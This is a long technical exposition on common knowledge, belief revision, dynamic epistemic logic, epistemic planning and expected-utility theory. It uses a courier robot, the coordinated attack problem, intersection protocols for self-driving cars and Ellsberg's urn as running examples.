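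Any protocol that prevents either general from attacking alone therefore also prevents them from attacking together. Halpern and Moses show that the generals cannot even guarantee that if one attacks, the other will attack eventually. In the muddy children puzzle, a finite level of "everyone knows" was enough for the children to act. The generals can reach any finite level if enough messengers get through, but no finite level is enough for them to coordinate an attack.

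A and B can coordinate their attack if they accept a small risk. Suppose each messenger gets through nine times in ten, independently of the others. A sends ten messengers and attacks at dawn regardless, and B attacks if at least one arrives. A then attacks alone with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

### Is common knowledge ever attainable?

Guaranteed delivery does not produce common knowledge if the delivery time is uncertain. Suppose courier a sends b an undated message at time s, and both know that messages arrive either immediately or after exactly ε seconds. Courier a can be sure that b has the message only at s + ε. For all b knows, the message arrived immediately, so b must wait ε seconds after receiving it to be sure that a knows b has it. But b may have received it as late as s + ε, so a cannot be sure that b knows this until s + 2ε. Each further round of "a knows that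 b knows" takes another ε seconds, and common knowledge requires infinitely many rounds. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996), in *Common knowledge revisited*, point out that this is true even if ε is a nanosecond.

Common knowledge is unattainable because the local states of all members of the group would have to change at the same instant. If a fact is common knowledge, every member knows that it is, so it cannot become common knowledge for one member before another. The infinite definition of common knowledge is not the cause. In a system where each agent has finitely many local states, common knowledge is equivalent to some finite number of levels of "everyone knows", and it is still unattainable.

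Halpern and Moses argue that practical systems always have some uncertainty about when processors start and how long messages take. They prove that in such systems no fact becomes common knowledge unless it was at the start. Strictly speaking, even the muddy children cannot gain common knowledge from their father's announcement, because they may take in his words at slightly different moments. This seems paradoxical, since computers coordinate and people make agreements every day.

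One solution is to model time more coarsely. If every child hears the father within one time step, the announcement is common knowledge in the model. Halpern and Moses consider this safe if the agents never observe anything that contradicts the assumption that they heard him simultaneously. The assumption can fail if somebody acts after one agent has heard and before another has. For example, the sites of a distributed database may record a transaction at slightly different times, and a program that reads two of them in between can get conflicting answers.

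Another is to remove the uncertainty. If couriers a and b share a clock and the message includes its sending time s, its content becomes common knowledge when the clock reads s + ε, because both know it must have arrived by then.

Many joint tasks do not require agents to act at exactly the same time, so weaker forms of common knowledge are enough. In each form below, the agents know the fact and know that they share that form of common knowledge of it.

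| Form | When each agent knows the fact | Joint action it suits | Conditions under which messages can produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge | At the same instant | Simultaneous | A shared clock, or an exactly known delay |
| ε-common knowledge | At some moment within the same interval of length ε | Within ε of each other | Every message reaches everyone within ε of the first arrival |
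| Eventual common knowledge | At some time in the run | Sooner or later | Delivery is certain, with no time limit |
| Time-stamped common knowledge | When its own clock reads T | At an agreed clock reading | Known limits on delays and on differences between clocks |

In *Common Knowledge, Regained*, Gonczarowski and Moses (2024) redefine common knowledge by attaching each agent's knowledge to an event that the agent can observe, such as sending or receiving a message. When a sender and a receiver exchange a message, a fact is common knowledge between them if the sender knows the fact when sending, and also knows that the receiver will get the message and will then know the fact, the receiver knows on getting the message that the sender knew all this, and so on at every level. If carrier pigeons always arrive but take between seven and eight hours, the content of a note is common knowledge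 in this sense between the sender when the pigeon leaves and the receiver when it arrives. The new definition agrees with the old one when knowledge does not change over time, and a version of Aumann's agreement theorem still holds for it.

Gonczarowski and Moses also give the generals a task they can achieve. The generals want to attack at sundown if conditions are right, and each needs at least an hour to prepare. At about noon one of them learns that conditions are right and sends a messenger, who is certain to arrive but takes between one and two hours. Neither general has an accurate clock. Common knowledge in the old sense does not arise before sundown, and by then it is too late to prepare. In the new sense, the good conditions are common knowledge between the first general as the messenger leaves and the second as the messenger arrives. The first can therefore begin preparing at the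 departure and the second at the arrival.

The redefinition explains why so much coordination succeeds, but it does not make simultaneous action any easier. The generals here attack together because both can see the sunset. The redefinition does not help Gray's generals either, because their messenger may be captured, so the sender has no guarantee that the other general will ever receive the message.

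### Programs that test for knowledge

If an action requires knowledge, a designer can start by writing a knowledge-based program, which tests for that knowledge, such as "if you know that room 4 is empty, go in; otherwise wait". A computer cannot run this program directly, so the designer replaces each knowledge test with an ordinary condition on the agent's local state, such as "the panel is green". The condition must be true in exactly the local states where the agent has the knowledge, given all the runs that the finished program can produce.

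This shifts the problem of logical omniscience from the robot to the designer, who works out in advance what follows from each local state. But the definition is circular, because what an agent knows depends on which runs are possible, which in turn depends on the program. Suppose a robot has one chance to switch on a lamp, nobody else can do so, and the robot observes nothing. The program "if you know the lamp will stay off, switch it on" has no implementation. If the robot switches the lamp on, the lamp comes on in every run, so the test was false and the robot should have done nothing. If it does nothing, the lamp stays off in every run, so the test was true and it should have acted. The program "if you know the lamp will come on, switch it on" has two implementations, because acting and not acting are both consistent with the test.

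Both of these tests concern the future. If the tests concern only the present and the past, and all the agents share a clock, there is exactly one implementation, apart from differences in states that never occur. The agents' initial knowledge determines their first actions, which determine what is possible one step later, and so on.

### Cars at an intersection

*A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Intersection Protocols* (Alpturer, Halpern and van der Meyden, 2024) uses this method to replace traffic lights with radio messages between self-driving cars. In its model, cars queue in the lanes leading to an intersection. A move is a pair of an incoming and an outgoing lane, and a table lists which moves can happen together without a collision. In each round, the car at the front of each queue either goes or waits. Safety means cars never make conflicting moves in the same round, and liveness means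 every car at the front eventually gets through. The design has to work for any pattern of arrivals and for some patterns of radio failure.

The analysis starts with an intersection policy, which takes the full history of arrivals and radio failures and gives the set of moves permitted in the next round. No car has this full history. Unlike an agent's policy, an intersection policy does not depend on a local state. A simple example is a traffic light, which cycles through sets of compatible moves. A more complex policy gives priority to lanes with an ambulance.

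In the first knowledge-based program, a car goes if it knows that it is at the front and that the policy permits its move. If the policy never permits conflicting moves, any implementation is safe, because a car waits when it is unsure whether it may go. Alpturer and colleagues also prove the converse, that every safe protocol in which only front cars go implements this program for some conflict-free policy.

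However, with a traffic light as the policy, cars still wait at a red light when nobody is coming. A second program therefore also lets a car go without the policy's permission if the car knows that its move is compatible with the moves of all higher-priority cars that are about to go. Cars that the policy permits to go have the highest priority, followed by cars in the other lanes, in an order whose starting point can change from round to round.

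Alpturer and colleagues judge such a program by lexicographic optimality, which compares two protocols under the same arrivals and failures at the first round where they send different cars through. One protocol beats another if, whenever the two differ, it sends through all the cars that the other does in that round and at least one more. The two must differ in at least one case. A protocol is lexicographically optimal if no correct protocol with the same exchange of information beats it. A more natural definition would call a protocol optimal if no other gets some car through earlier without ever delaying another. Alpturer and colleagues show that a protocol can meet this definition and still make a car wait for no reason, because letting it go would change what later cars observe and do.

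If all the cars share a clock, and each car knows the current priority order and whether the policy permits its move, the second program has exactly one implementation. This implementation is safe and lexicographically optimal, and it is live if the policy permits every move again and again.

To get code that a car can run, Alpturer and colleagues take the simplest policy, which permits nothing, and rotate the priority order so that each lane takes a turn at being first. Each car lists the moves that cars might make in the lanes that come before its own in this order. It goes if its own move is compatible with every move on the list.

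Suppose the northern approach has priority, the southern one is next, and a car from the south wants to drive straight on. Without radio, it has to allow for a car from the north turning left across its path, so it waits even if the northern approach is empty. The cars then behave much as they would at traffic lights, which is optimal for cars that exchange no information. In the second version, each front car broadcasts its lane and its intended exit. If the car from the north signals a right turn, the car from the south can go in the same round. If the southern car receives no message, it must still allow for a car with a broken transmitter. This version is safe, live and optimal even when transmitters stop working or lose individual messages, and it can include older cars without radios.

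These proofs are about a model that leaves out some of what happens on real roads. In the model, cars never break down in the intersection, their position sensors are always right, and they act in synchronized rounds. They also all follow the protocol, although a driver in a hurry might prefer a protocol that announces false intentions. Alpturer and colleagues leave the problem of cars that deviate to cross sooner for future work.

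### Letting a computer find the tests

Working out these conditions by hand is laborious, even for a single protocol. *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (Alpturer, Huang and van der Meyden, 2025) automates this with MCK, a model checker for logics of knowledge. A model checker exhaustively tests whether a formula holds in a finite model of a system. MCK can also perform synthesis, which here means finding the conditions that turn a knowledge-based program into an ordinary one.

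The test case is consensus. Each of n agents starts with a preferred value, and up to t of them may fail. The agents that do not fail must all decide on the same value in the same round, and at least one agent must have preferred that value at the start. In the knowledge-based program, each agent waits until it knows, assuming it has not failed itself, that the working agents share a form of common knowledge that some agent started with a particular value. It then decides on the lowest such value.

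The user of MCK describes the agents, their messages and the possible failures, and leaves gaps in the program where the knowledge tests belong, each with the knowledge formula it must match. MCK computes which situations are possible in each round and fills each gap with a condition on what the agent can observe. With three agents, at most one crash and two possible values, it finds that no agent can decide after one round, but after two rounds an agent can decide on any value it has received.

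This example uses a textbook protocol called FloodSet, in which agents repeatedly broadcast every value they have seen. The textbook has them decide after t + 1 rounds, where t is the maximum number of crashes. At least one of these rounds has no crash, and after that round all the surviving agents have the same set of values. MCK showed that this is sometimes longer than necessary. With three agents and up to two crashes, the agents can decide after two rounds instead of three, because either one of the two rounds has no crash or only one agent is left and disagreement is impossible. In general, n − 1 rounds are enough for n agents if t is at least n − 1. If each agent also counts the messages it receives, it can decide as soon as it hears from nobody but itself.

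The method works only for very small systems. On a desktop computer with a ten-minute limit per run, synthesis for FloodSet reached five agents with at most two failures, finishing in 2 minutes 42 seconds. With the message count added, no five-agent case finished. When agents could decide at different times, synthesis reached only three agents. In early trials with longer runs, Alpturer and colleagues found that a few more cases finished within five hours, but many were still unfinished after two days. One reason synthesis scales poorly is that n agents send n(n − 1) messages per round, and the data structure MCK uses to represent sets of states tends to work for only 100 to 200 yes-or-no variables.

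Checking a proposed condition is easier than finding one, and for FloodSet it was feasible for up to six agents with at most one failure. Alpturer and colleagues therefore suggest using synthesis on small cases to guess the general rule, checking the guess on slightly larger cases, and then proving it by hand. They did this for FloodSet and proved its earlier stopping rule correct for any number of agents and crashes.

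## How beliefs change with evidence, surprises and unseen actions

The protocols for cars and for consensus depend on knowledge, which is true by definition. A courier robot with year-old booking records has to act on beliefs, some of which are false. Logicians write Bᵢφ for "agent i believes that φ" and evaluate it the same way as knowledge, except that the accessibility links lead only to the worlds that i takes seriously, which may not include the actual world.

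The usual logic of belief is KD45, named after its axioms. It keeps axioms K, 4 and 5 from the logic of knowledge, and replaces T ("whatever i knows is true") with the weaker axiom D:

¬Bᵢ(φ ∧ ¬φ), or "i does not believe a contradiction".

Axiom D corresponds to a serial relation, in which every world links to at least one world. An agent that satisfies KD45 can be wrong about room 4, but not about its own beliefs. By axioms 4 and 5, it believes that it has the beliefs it has and lacks the ones it lacks.

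### Conditioning, and where it stops

Suppose the courier assigns probability 0.2 to people being in room 4, and then looks at the gap under the door. The gap is lit nine times in ten when the room is in use and one time in ten when it is empty. Conditioning replaces the probability of a hypothesis H with its probability given the evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

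The second form is Bayes's rule. If the gap is dark, the probability that the room is in use becomes

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.02 / 0.74 ≈ 0.027.

This is below the threshold of 1/15 implied by the owner's utilities, so the courier goes in. If the gap is lit, the probability is 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69, and the courier waits. An agent that keeps acting and observing repeats this calculation at each step.

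The formula divides by P(E), so it gives no answer if the evidence had probability zero. Suppose a programmer has set the probability that anyone uses room 4 on a Sunday to 0, and one Sunday somebody opens the door from the inside. P(H and E) and P(E) are both 0, and 0/0 is undefined. Weaker evidence, such as a light under the door, has a positive probability because people forget to switch lights off, but conditioning on it leaves the probability of a meeting at 0.

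Conditioning also creates new zeros. If reception reports that room 4 is empty and the courier conditions on "room 4 is empty", a later correction has probability 0. Conditioning on "reception reported that room 4 is empty" is safer because it leaves some probability that the report is wrong. Designers can avoid zeros this way for the errors they anticipate, but an agent also needs a way to respond to errors they didn't anticipate.

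### Revising a belief

Belief revision is the theory of how to accept information that contradicts what one believes. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a set of conditions for doing this rationally, now called the AGM postulates. An agent's beliefs are a set K of sentences that includes everything that follows from them. Expansion, K + p, adds p and all the new consequences and removes nothing. Revision, K * p, may also remove old beliefs. Thielscher and Son (2026), in *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)*, list eight postulates, of which these are the basic six:

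| Postulate | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K * p includes all its consequences | The result is again a full set of beliefs |
| Success | p ∈ K * p | The agent accepts the new information |
| Inclusion | K * p ⊆ K + p | It adds only what follows from its old beliefs and p |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K * p = K + p | If p fits its old beliefs, it gives none of them up |
| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K * p | It does not end up with a contradiction |
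| Extensionality | If p and q are equivalent, K * p = K * q | The wording of the information makes no difference |

Under the other two postulates, revising by "p and q" gives the same result as revising by p and then expanding by q, as long as q is compatible with K * p.

These conditions do not determine which old beliefs the agent should give up. To choose, it needs a ranking of the possible worlds by plausibility. In 1988, Adam Grove pictured this ranking as concentric spheres, with the most plausible worlds in the innermost one. The agent believes whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds. To revise by p, it considers only the worlds where p is true and believes whatever is true in all the most plausible of those.

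Suppose the courier ranks four worlds on a Sunday as follows.

| Rank | Booking records | Room 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most plausible) | Current | Free |
| 2 | Out of date | Free |
| 3 | Out of date | In use |
| 4 | Current | In use |

At first the courier believes that the records are current and the room is free. Then it hears voices inside. In the most plausible world where the room is in use, which has rank 3, the records are out of date, so the courier now believes that too. If ranks 3 and 4 were swapped, it would have started with the same beliefs but concluded that somebody was holding an unbooked meeting. Revising beliefs with either ranking satisfies the AGM postulates.

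If there really is an unbooked meeting, the courier's belief that the records are current was true, and the courier has just dropped it because it learned something else true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) describes a stronger notion, called safe belief or defeasible knowledge, that rules this out. An agent safely believes a proposition if it would keep believing it whatever further truths it learned. In a ranked model, this means that the proposition is true at every world at least as plausible as the actual one. The actual world here has rank 4 and the records are out of date at ranks 2 and 3, so the courier's belief was true but not safe.

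### Revising more than once

The AGM postulates do not determine the agent's ranking after a revision, so they place few limits on how it handles the next surprise. An extreme method, full-meet revision, satisfies all the postulates. If the new information is consistent with the old beliefs, the agent adds it. Otherwise, the agent discards all its old beliefs and keeps only the new information and its consequences.

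Suppose the courier believes that the light in room 4 is on exactly when the room is in use, but has no opinion about whether the room is in use. Reception reports that the room is in use, then corrects this and says it is free. Under full-meet revision, the first report leads the courier to believe that the room is in use and the light is on. The correction contradicts this, so the courier is left believing only that the room is free and loses its belief about how the light relates to the room's use. If reception had reported that the room was free in the first place, the courier would have believed that the room was free and the light was off.

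Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four further postulates in 1997 for an agent that revises by p and then by q:

- DP1: if q implies p, the result is the same as revising by q alone.
- DP2: if q contradicts p, the result is again the same as revising by q alone.
- DP3: if revising by q alone would make the agent believe p, it still believes p after both revisions.
- DP4: if revising by q alone would not make the agent reject p, it does not reject p after both revisions.

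Full-meet revision breaks DP2 in the example. DP1 and DP2 mean that accepting p must not change how the p-worlds are ranked against each other, or how the other worlds are ranked against each other. If the courier's revision satisfied both, it would still rank "free and dark" above "free and lit" after the mistaken report, and would return to "free and dark" after the correction.

Two policies can satisfy all four postulates, DP1 to DP4, and still lead to different beliefs, so a designer has to choose between them. When the courier with four ranked worlds hears voices, one policy moves only the most plausible world where the room is in use to the front. Another moves both worlds where the room is in use ahead of both where it is free. If reception then confirms that the records are current, the courier concludes under the first policy that the room is free, despite the voices, and under the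 second that there is an unbooked meeting.

### Events that some agents miss

Evidence often reaches one agent and not another. In the muddy children puzzle everyone hears the father, so deleting worlds for everybody is enough. Alexandru Baltag, Lawrence Moss and Sławomir Solecki generalized this in 1998 with action models, which represent uncertainty about events in the same way that Kripke models represent uncertainty about facts. An action model consists of:

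- a finite set of events that might be taking place;
- for each agent, a relation that links an event e to every event the agent considers possible when e occurs;
- for each event, a precondition, which is a formula that must be true for the event to occur.

Suppose a coin lies heads up in a closed box. Neither Anne nor Bill knows which side is up, and this is common knowledge. While Bill is looking elsewhere, Anne opens the box and sees heads, and Bill believes that nothing has happened. The initial Kripke model has two worlds, heads and tails, and in each world Anne and Bill both consider either world possible. The action model has two events, "look" and "nothing". In "look", Anne sees heads, so the precondition is that the coin is heads up. "Nothing" has a precondition that is always true. When "look" occurs, Anne considers only "look" possible and Bill considers only "nothing" possible.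 When "nothing" occurs, both consider only "nothing" possible.

The product update combines the two models in four steps.

1. Pair every world with every event. This gives (heads, look), (heads, nothing), (tails, look) and (tails, nothing).
2. Delete each pair whose world does not satisfy the event's precondition. This removes (tails, look), because Anne cannot see heads on a coin that is tails up.
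3. For each agent, link one pair to another if the agent's relations link both the first world to the second world and the first event to the second event.
4. Copy the facts from the old worlds. The new actual world is the actual world paired with the actual event, (heads, look).

| World | Anne's links lead to | Bill's links lead to |
|---|---|---|
| (heads, look), the actual world | (heads, look) | (heads, nothing) and (tails, nothing) |
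| (heads, nothing) | (heads, nothing) and (tails, nothing) | (heads, nothing) and (tails, nothing) |
| (tails, nothing) | (heads, nothing) and (tails, nothing) | (heads, nothing) and (tails, nothing) |

In the actual world, Anne knows that the coin is heads up. Bill still has no opinion about the coin, but he now falsely believes that Anne does not know which side is up, because in both of the worlds he considers possible, her links lead to a heads world and a tails world. Bill has no link from the actual world to itself, so axiom T fails for him, but all the axioms of KD45 still hold.

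In another action model, Bill watches Anne look at the coin but cannot see it himself. The events are "Anne sees heads" and "Anne sees tails", and Bill cannot tell them apart. The update leaves two worlds, and Bill knows that Anne knows which side is up. If Bill has instead left the room and wonders whether she looked, the model adds a third event, "nothing", and the result has four worlds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* works through a similar case with playing cards.

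The product update can give Bill false beliefs that it cannot always correct. Suppose Anne then announces publicly, "I know that it is heads." The announcement deletes every world where she does not know this, leaving only (heads, look). Bill had no link from that world to itself, so he now has no links at all and believes every statement, including contradictions. van Eijck, in *Dynamic Epistemic Logics*, traces the problem to axiom D, which requires each world to have a link to some world (seriality). The update preserves the properties behind axioms 4 and 5, but it may delete every world that a remaining world links to.

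### Revision with several agents

Bill could recover if he had ranked "Anne has looked" as implausible instead of ruling it out, because he could then fall back on a world where she had looked when she spoke. Models with a plausibility order for each agent work this way, but most epistemic planning programs use plain Kripke models. Thielscher and Son ask whether revision can work without the orders. They use a single Kripke model for everyone's beliefs and revise it by statements of the form "agent a believes φ", where φ is about the environment and not about anyone's beliefs.

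This restriction avoids a known difficulty. Suppose somebody tells Bill, "The coin is heads up and you don't believe it." This may be true when he hears it, but once he believes the coin is heads up, the second half of the statement is false. The Success postulate therefore fails for some statements about beliefs. It can still hold if Bill changes only his beliefs about the situation just before he heard the statement.

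Thielscher and Son generalize the AGM and Darwiche–Pearl postulates to several agents and also require that one agent's revision not make another's beliefs inconsistent. They then test three methods of revision.

The first, full-meet revision, satisfies the generalized AGM postulates and all the Darwiche–Pearl postulates except DP2, but it also erases other agents' beliefs. If couriers a and b share the belief that room 4 is free, and a learns that it is in use, b also loses its belief about the room.

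The second method uses an action model in which the other agents notice nothing. If the new information is consistent with a's beliefs, the update deletes the worlds that conflict with the information. If a believes the opposite, the update changes each world that a considers possible just enough to make the information true. This satisfies the AGM postulates and doesn't change the other agents' beliefs about the environment, but DP1 and DP2 hold only under extra conditions. DP2 holds only if the agent already has an opinion on the question.

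The courier with the light shows why. The courier starts with two possible worlds, "in use and lit" and "free and dark". The mistaken report deletes the second. The correction then changes the first into "free and lit", so the courier believes the light is on in an empty room. Without the mistaken report, it would have believed the light was off.

The third method always changes worlds and never deletes them. Thielscher and Son state that it satisfies all the postulates if the rule for changing single worlds satisfies the classical ones, but the same example casts doubt on this. When the courier hears that the room is in use, "free and dark" becomes "in use and dark". The courier then considers both "in use and lit" and "in use and dark" possible, so it has no opinion about the light. But the report was consistent with its old beliefs, so by Vacuity the courier should have kept the connection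 between light and use, and concluded that the light was on. A different rule for changing worlds doesn't help. If "free and dark" always became "in use and lit", a courier that believed the light was off whether or not the room was in use would lose that belief.

A plain Kripke model records which worlds an agent considers possible, but not which others it would consider if evidence ruled those out. Thielscher and Son suggest that approaches based on an ordering may be necessary. They leave the revision of beliefs about other agents' beliefs for later work.

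### Planning for a state of knowledge

In epistemic planning, the goal is a state of knowledge or belief, such as "Anne knows that the coin is heads up and Bill does not". The input is a Kripke model with its actual world marked, a set of action models and a goal formula. A plan is a sequence of these actions that leads to a model where the goal is true. If the coin is in a box, Anne could reach the example goal by looking inside while Bill watches. If the goal also includes "Bill believes that Anne does not know", she has to look in secret.

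Ordinary planning with n yes-or-no facts has at most 2ⁿ states, so an exhaustive search eventually ends. Epistemic planning has no such limit, because worlds with the same facts can differ in what agents believe. Anne's look turned two worlds into three, and further actions can keep enlarging the model. Researchers already knew that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a plan exists. *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (Achilleos, 2026) proves that this holds even when no action changes any facts and no precondition contains beliefs about beliefs.

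The proof is a reduction from Post's correspondence problem. In this problem, each tile in a set has one string of 0s and 1s on its top half and another on its bottom half. The task is to decide whether some sequence of these tiles, with repeats allowed, reads the same in both rows. For example, the tiles 1/11 and 10/0, placed in that order, give 110 in both rows. Emil Post proved that no algorithm can solve this problem for every set of tiles.

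Achilleos turns each set of tiles into a planning problem. The Kripke model contains two paths of worlds, one spelling out the top row and the other the bottom row. Each tile has an action that adds its two strings to the ends of the paths. Another action ends this stage, after which the only available actions remove the last symbol from both paths. If the two symbols differ, the plan fails. The goal is to shrink both paths back to their starting point without a failure. A plan therefore exists exactly when the tiles have a matching sequence, so an algorithm that decides whether a plan exists would also solve Post's problem.

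Several restrictions make plan existence decidable:

- All preconditions and effects concern only facts, not beliefs.
- Plans have a maximum length.
- No two events in an action can have preconditions that are true together. Each world then pairs with at most one event, so the model never grows. Anne's secret look breaks this rule, because both "look" and "nothing" can occur in the heads world.
- There is only one agent, and it knows what it does not know. Worlds with the same facts can then merge, each action can only delete worlds, and no plan needs more steps than there are worlds at the start. The problem is NP-complete.
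- Knowledge is commutative, meaning that if a knows that b knows something, b also knows that a knows it. *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)* (2023) adds this axiom to S5. It rules out the earlier three-world model of two couriers, where a knows that b knows room 4 is free, but b does not know that a knows.
- Agents reason about one another only to a fixed depth. Feng and Lakemeyer (2026), in *Decidable Multi-agent Epistemic Planning*, give an algorithm of this kind that finds the shortest plan.

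Limiting how deeply formulas can nest knowledge and belief also helps keep models small. *Better Bounded Bisimulation Contractions (Preprint)* (2024) shows how to find the smallest model that agrees with the original on all formulas up to a chosen depth. *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (2024) builds a planning algorithm on this idea. For example, "Bill believes that Anne does not know" has depth two, so a planner that only has to check this formula in the final model can ignore deeper differences in that model.

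Even when a plan exists, finding it can take too long. The simplest method, breadth-first search, tries all plans with one action, then all those with two, and so on. A heuristic can direct the search to more promising states by estimating how far each state is from the goal. Briglia, Fabiano and Mariani (2025), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics*, trained a graph neural network, a type of network that takes graphs as input, to make this estimate from a Kripke model. They collected training examples by exploring small problems and recording each state's distance from the nearest goal. Their planner expands the state with the lowest sum of actions already taken and estimated distance remaining. Ranking states by this sum solved 75 of 79 problems, while ranking them by the estimate alone solved 49.

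They then compared this planner with breadth-first search on 66 problems that were not in the training data, with a limit of ten minutes each. The averages below cover problems that both methods solved and leave out the most extreme values.

| | Learned heuristic | Breadth-first search |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 59 of 66 | 61 of 66 |
| States expanded | 64 | 242 |
| Time | 1.00 seconds | 0.92 seconds |
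| Actions in the plan | 7 | 6 |

The learned heuristic cut the number of states to about a quarter but saved no time, because the network evaluates states one by one and each evaluation is slow. Briglia and colleagues expect that evaluating states in batches would speed it up. In one domain, where few action sequences reach the goal, it solved 8 of 12 problems, while breadth-first search solved 10. A network trained on only two domains solved 55 of 59 problems across the benchmarks, the same as breadth-first search, but took about three times as long. It outperformed older hand-designed heuristics, solving 64 of 75 problems while they solved between 37 and 62.

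Other planners avoid searching through Kripke models. *Beyond Static Assumptions* (Hu, Li and Xu, 2026) extends a method that works out each agent's beliefs from what that agent has observed. Earlier versions assumed that anything an agent could not see stayed the same. In the new version, agents use past observations to predict how unseen values change, and their beliefs still satisfy KD45. Comparing such different planners requires shared test problems, which the International Planning Competition requested in its 2026 *call for domains* for its first epistemic planning track.

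## Choosing by expected utility

An epistemic planner ranks the plans that reach its goal only by length. The courier robot usually has to weigh outcomes against each other, because a parcel can arrive on time, late or broken. In the first example it used utilities of 10, 6 and −50, which the owner had simply picked. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to derive such numbers from choices among gambles, and what conditions those choices must meet for the numbers to exist.

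### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

A lottery is a probability distribution over a finite set of outcomes. L ≽ M means that the agent likes lottery L at least as much as M, and L ≻ M means that it strictly prefers L. The lottery pL + (1 − p)N gives L with probability p and N otherwise. The theorem has four axioms.

| Axiom | Condition | A courier that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | L ≽ M or M ≽ L (or both) | Neither ranks a late delivery against a noisy one nor finds them equally good |
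| Transitivity | If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N | Prefers the ramp to the lift, the lift to the stairs, and the stairs to the ramp |
| Continuity | If L ≻ M ≻ N, there are p and q strictly between 0 and 1 with pL + (1 − p)N ≻ M ≻ qL + (1 − q)N | Accepts no risk of an intrusion, however small, for a faster delivery |
| Independence | For any p above 0, L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N | Prefers the ramp to the lift, but reverses this if there is a one-in-ten chance that a colleague will take the parcel instead |

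If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function u such that L ≽ M exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high for L as for M. Any other function that does this has the form au + b, with a > 0.

The proof also gives a way to measure utilities. Suppose the courier has to carry a glass instrument across the site. We assign utility 1 to the owner's best outcome, an on-time delivery, and 0 to the worst, a broken instrument. To find the utility of a late delivery, we offer the owner a choice between a late delivery for certain and a gamble between the other two outcomes. If the gamble has a 0.9 chance of an on-time delivery, the owner takes it. If the chance is 0.7, the owner takes the late delivery. At 0.8 the owner is indifferent, so a late delivery has utility 0.8.

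The courier can now compare two routes.

| Route | On time (1) | Late (0.8) | Broken (0) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, over the loading ramp | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Slow, by the lift | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.812 |

It takes the slow route. The axioms require this choice because independence lets us replace each late delivery with the gamble that the owner finds equally good. The fast route then amounts to a 0.78 chance of an on-time delivery and a 0.22 chance of breakage, and the slow route to chances of 0.812 and 0.188. Both gambles now have the same two possible outcomes, so the owner prefers the one with the better chance of an on-time delivery. Calculating these chances involves treating a gamble inside a gamble as a single gamble with the same overall probabilities. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists that as a fifth axiom, Reduction, while Levine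 builds it into the definition of a lottery.

Choosing the route requires the owner's utilities for the three outcomes, not just their ranking. If a late delivery had utility 0.5, the ranking would be the same, but the fast route would have the higher expected utility, 0.75 to 0.545.

The difference in utility between "broken" and "late" is four times the difference between "late" and "on time" on every scale that leads to the same choices. But it is meaningless to call a late delivery 80 per cent as good as an on-time one, because adding 1 to every utility would change the percentage without changing any choice. The late delivery's utility of 0.8 also combines how much the owner minds lateness with how the owner feels about taking risks, and the theorem does not separate the two.

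The utilities summarize the agent's preferences, but the agent need not calculate with them or even store them. Unusual preferences can satisfy the axioms too, such as those of an owner who likes broken glass best. Experiments can test whether a real agent satisfies them, and *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports such tests on language models. An outcome can also be a whole course of events, and adding up rewards over time is one way to assign it a utility.

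If an owner literally means "never enter a room in use", their preferences violate continuity, which is why no finite penalty was large enough in the first example. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) represents strict priorities with lexicographic utilities. These are lists of numbers, and the agent compares the second numbers only if the first are equal.

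### Savage's theorem and Ellsberg's urn

Nobody tells the courier how likely the ramp is to be icy, so it cannot start from lotteries. Savage starts with acts, which assign an outcome to each state of the world. "Take the ramp", for example, might lead to an on-time delivery if the ramp is dry and a broken instrument if it is icy. Savage proves that if someone's preferences among acts satisfy certain conditions, there is exactly one probability distribution p, along with a utility function u, such that the person ranks each act x by

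Σ p(s) u(x(s)), summed over the states s.

The probabilities come from choices between bets. Suppose the owner can choose between winning a prize if the ramp is icy and winning the same prize if a ten-sided die shows 1 or 2. If the owner is indifferent between these bets, and would bet equally readily on any face of the die, the owner's probability of ice is 0.2. This works only if the prize is worth the same in every state, a condition that Benavoli and colleagues call state independence. If the prize were a bag of grit, the owner might bet on ice while thinking it unlikely, because grit is worth more on an icy day.

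Another of Savage's conditions, the sure-thing principle, is similar to independence. If two acts have the same outcome in some states, the preference between them must not depend on what that outcome is. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a choice in which many people break this principle. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Somebody draws one ball, and there are four possible bets.

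| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | 0 | 0 |
| II | 0 | $100 | 0 |
| III | $100 | 0 | $100 |
| IV | 0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer I to II, and also IV to III. If they maximise expected utility, the preference for I means they consider red more probable than black. The preference for IV means they consider "black or yellow" more probable than "red or yellow", and therefore black more probable than red. No probability distribution fits both preferences. Bets III and IV are I and II with $100 added for yellow, so the sure-thing principle rules out preferring I to II and IV to III. Ellsberg reported that some people kept these preferences after thinking about the conflict, and that Savage was one of them.

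In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that permits these choices, called maxmin expected utility. The agent has a set of probability distributions instead of one. It values each act by its lowest expected utility over the set and picks the act with the highest value. Suppose the set includes every possible mix of black and yellow balls, and winning has utility 1. Bet I is worth 1/3 whatever the mix. Bet II is worth 0, because there may be no black balls. Bet III is worth 1/3, because there may be no yellow balls, and bet IV is worth 2/3 whatever the mix. The agent therefore prefers I to II and IV to III.

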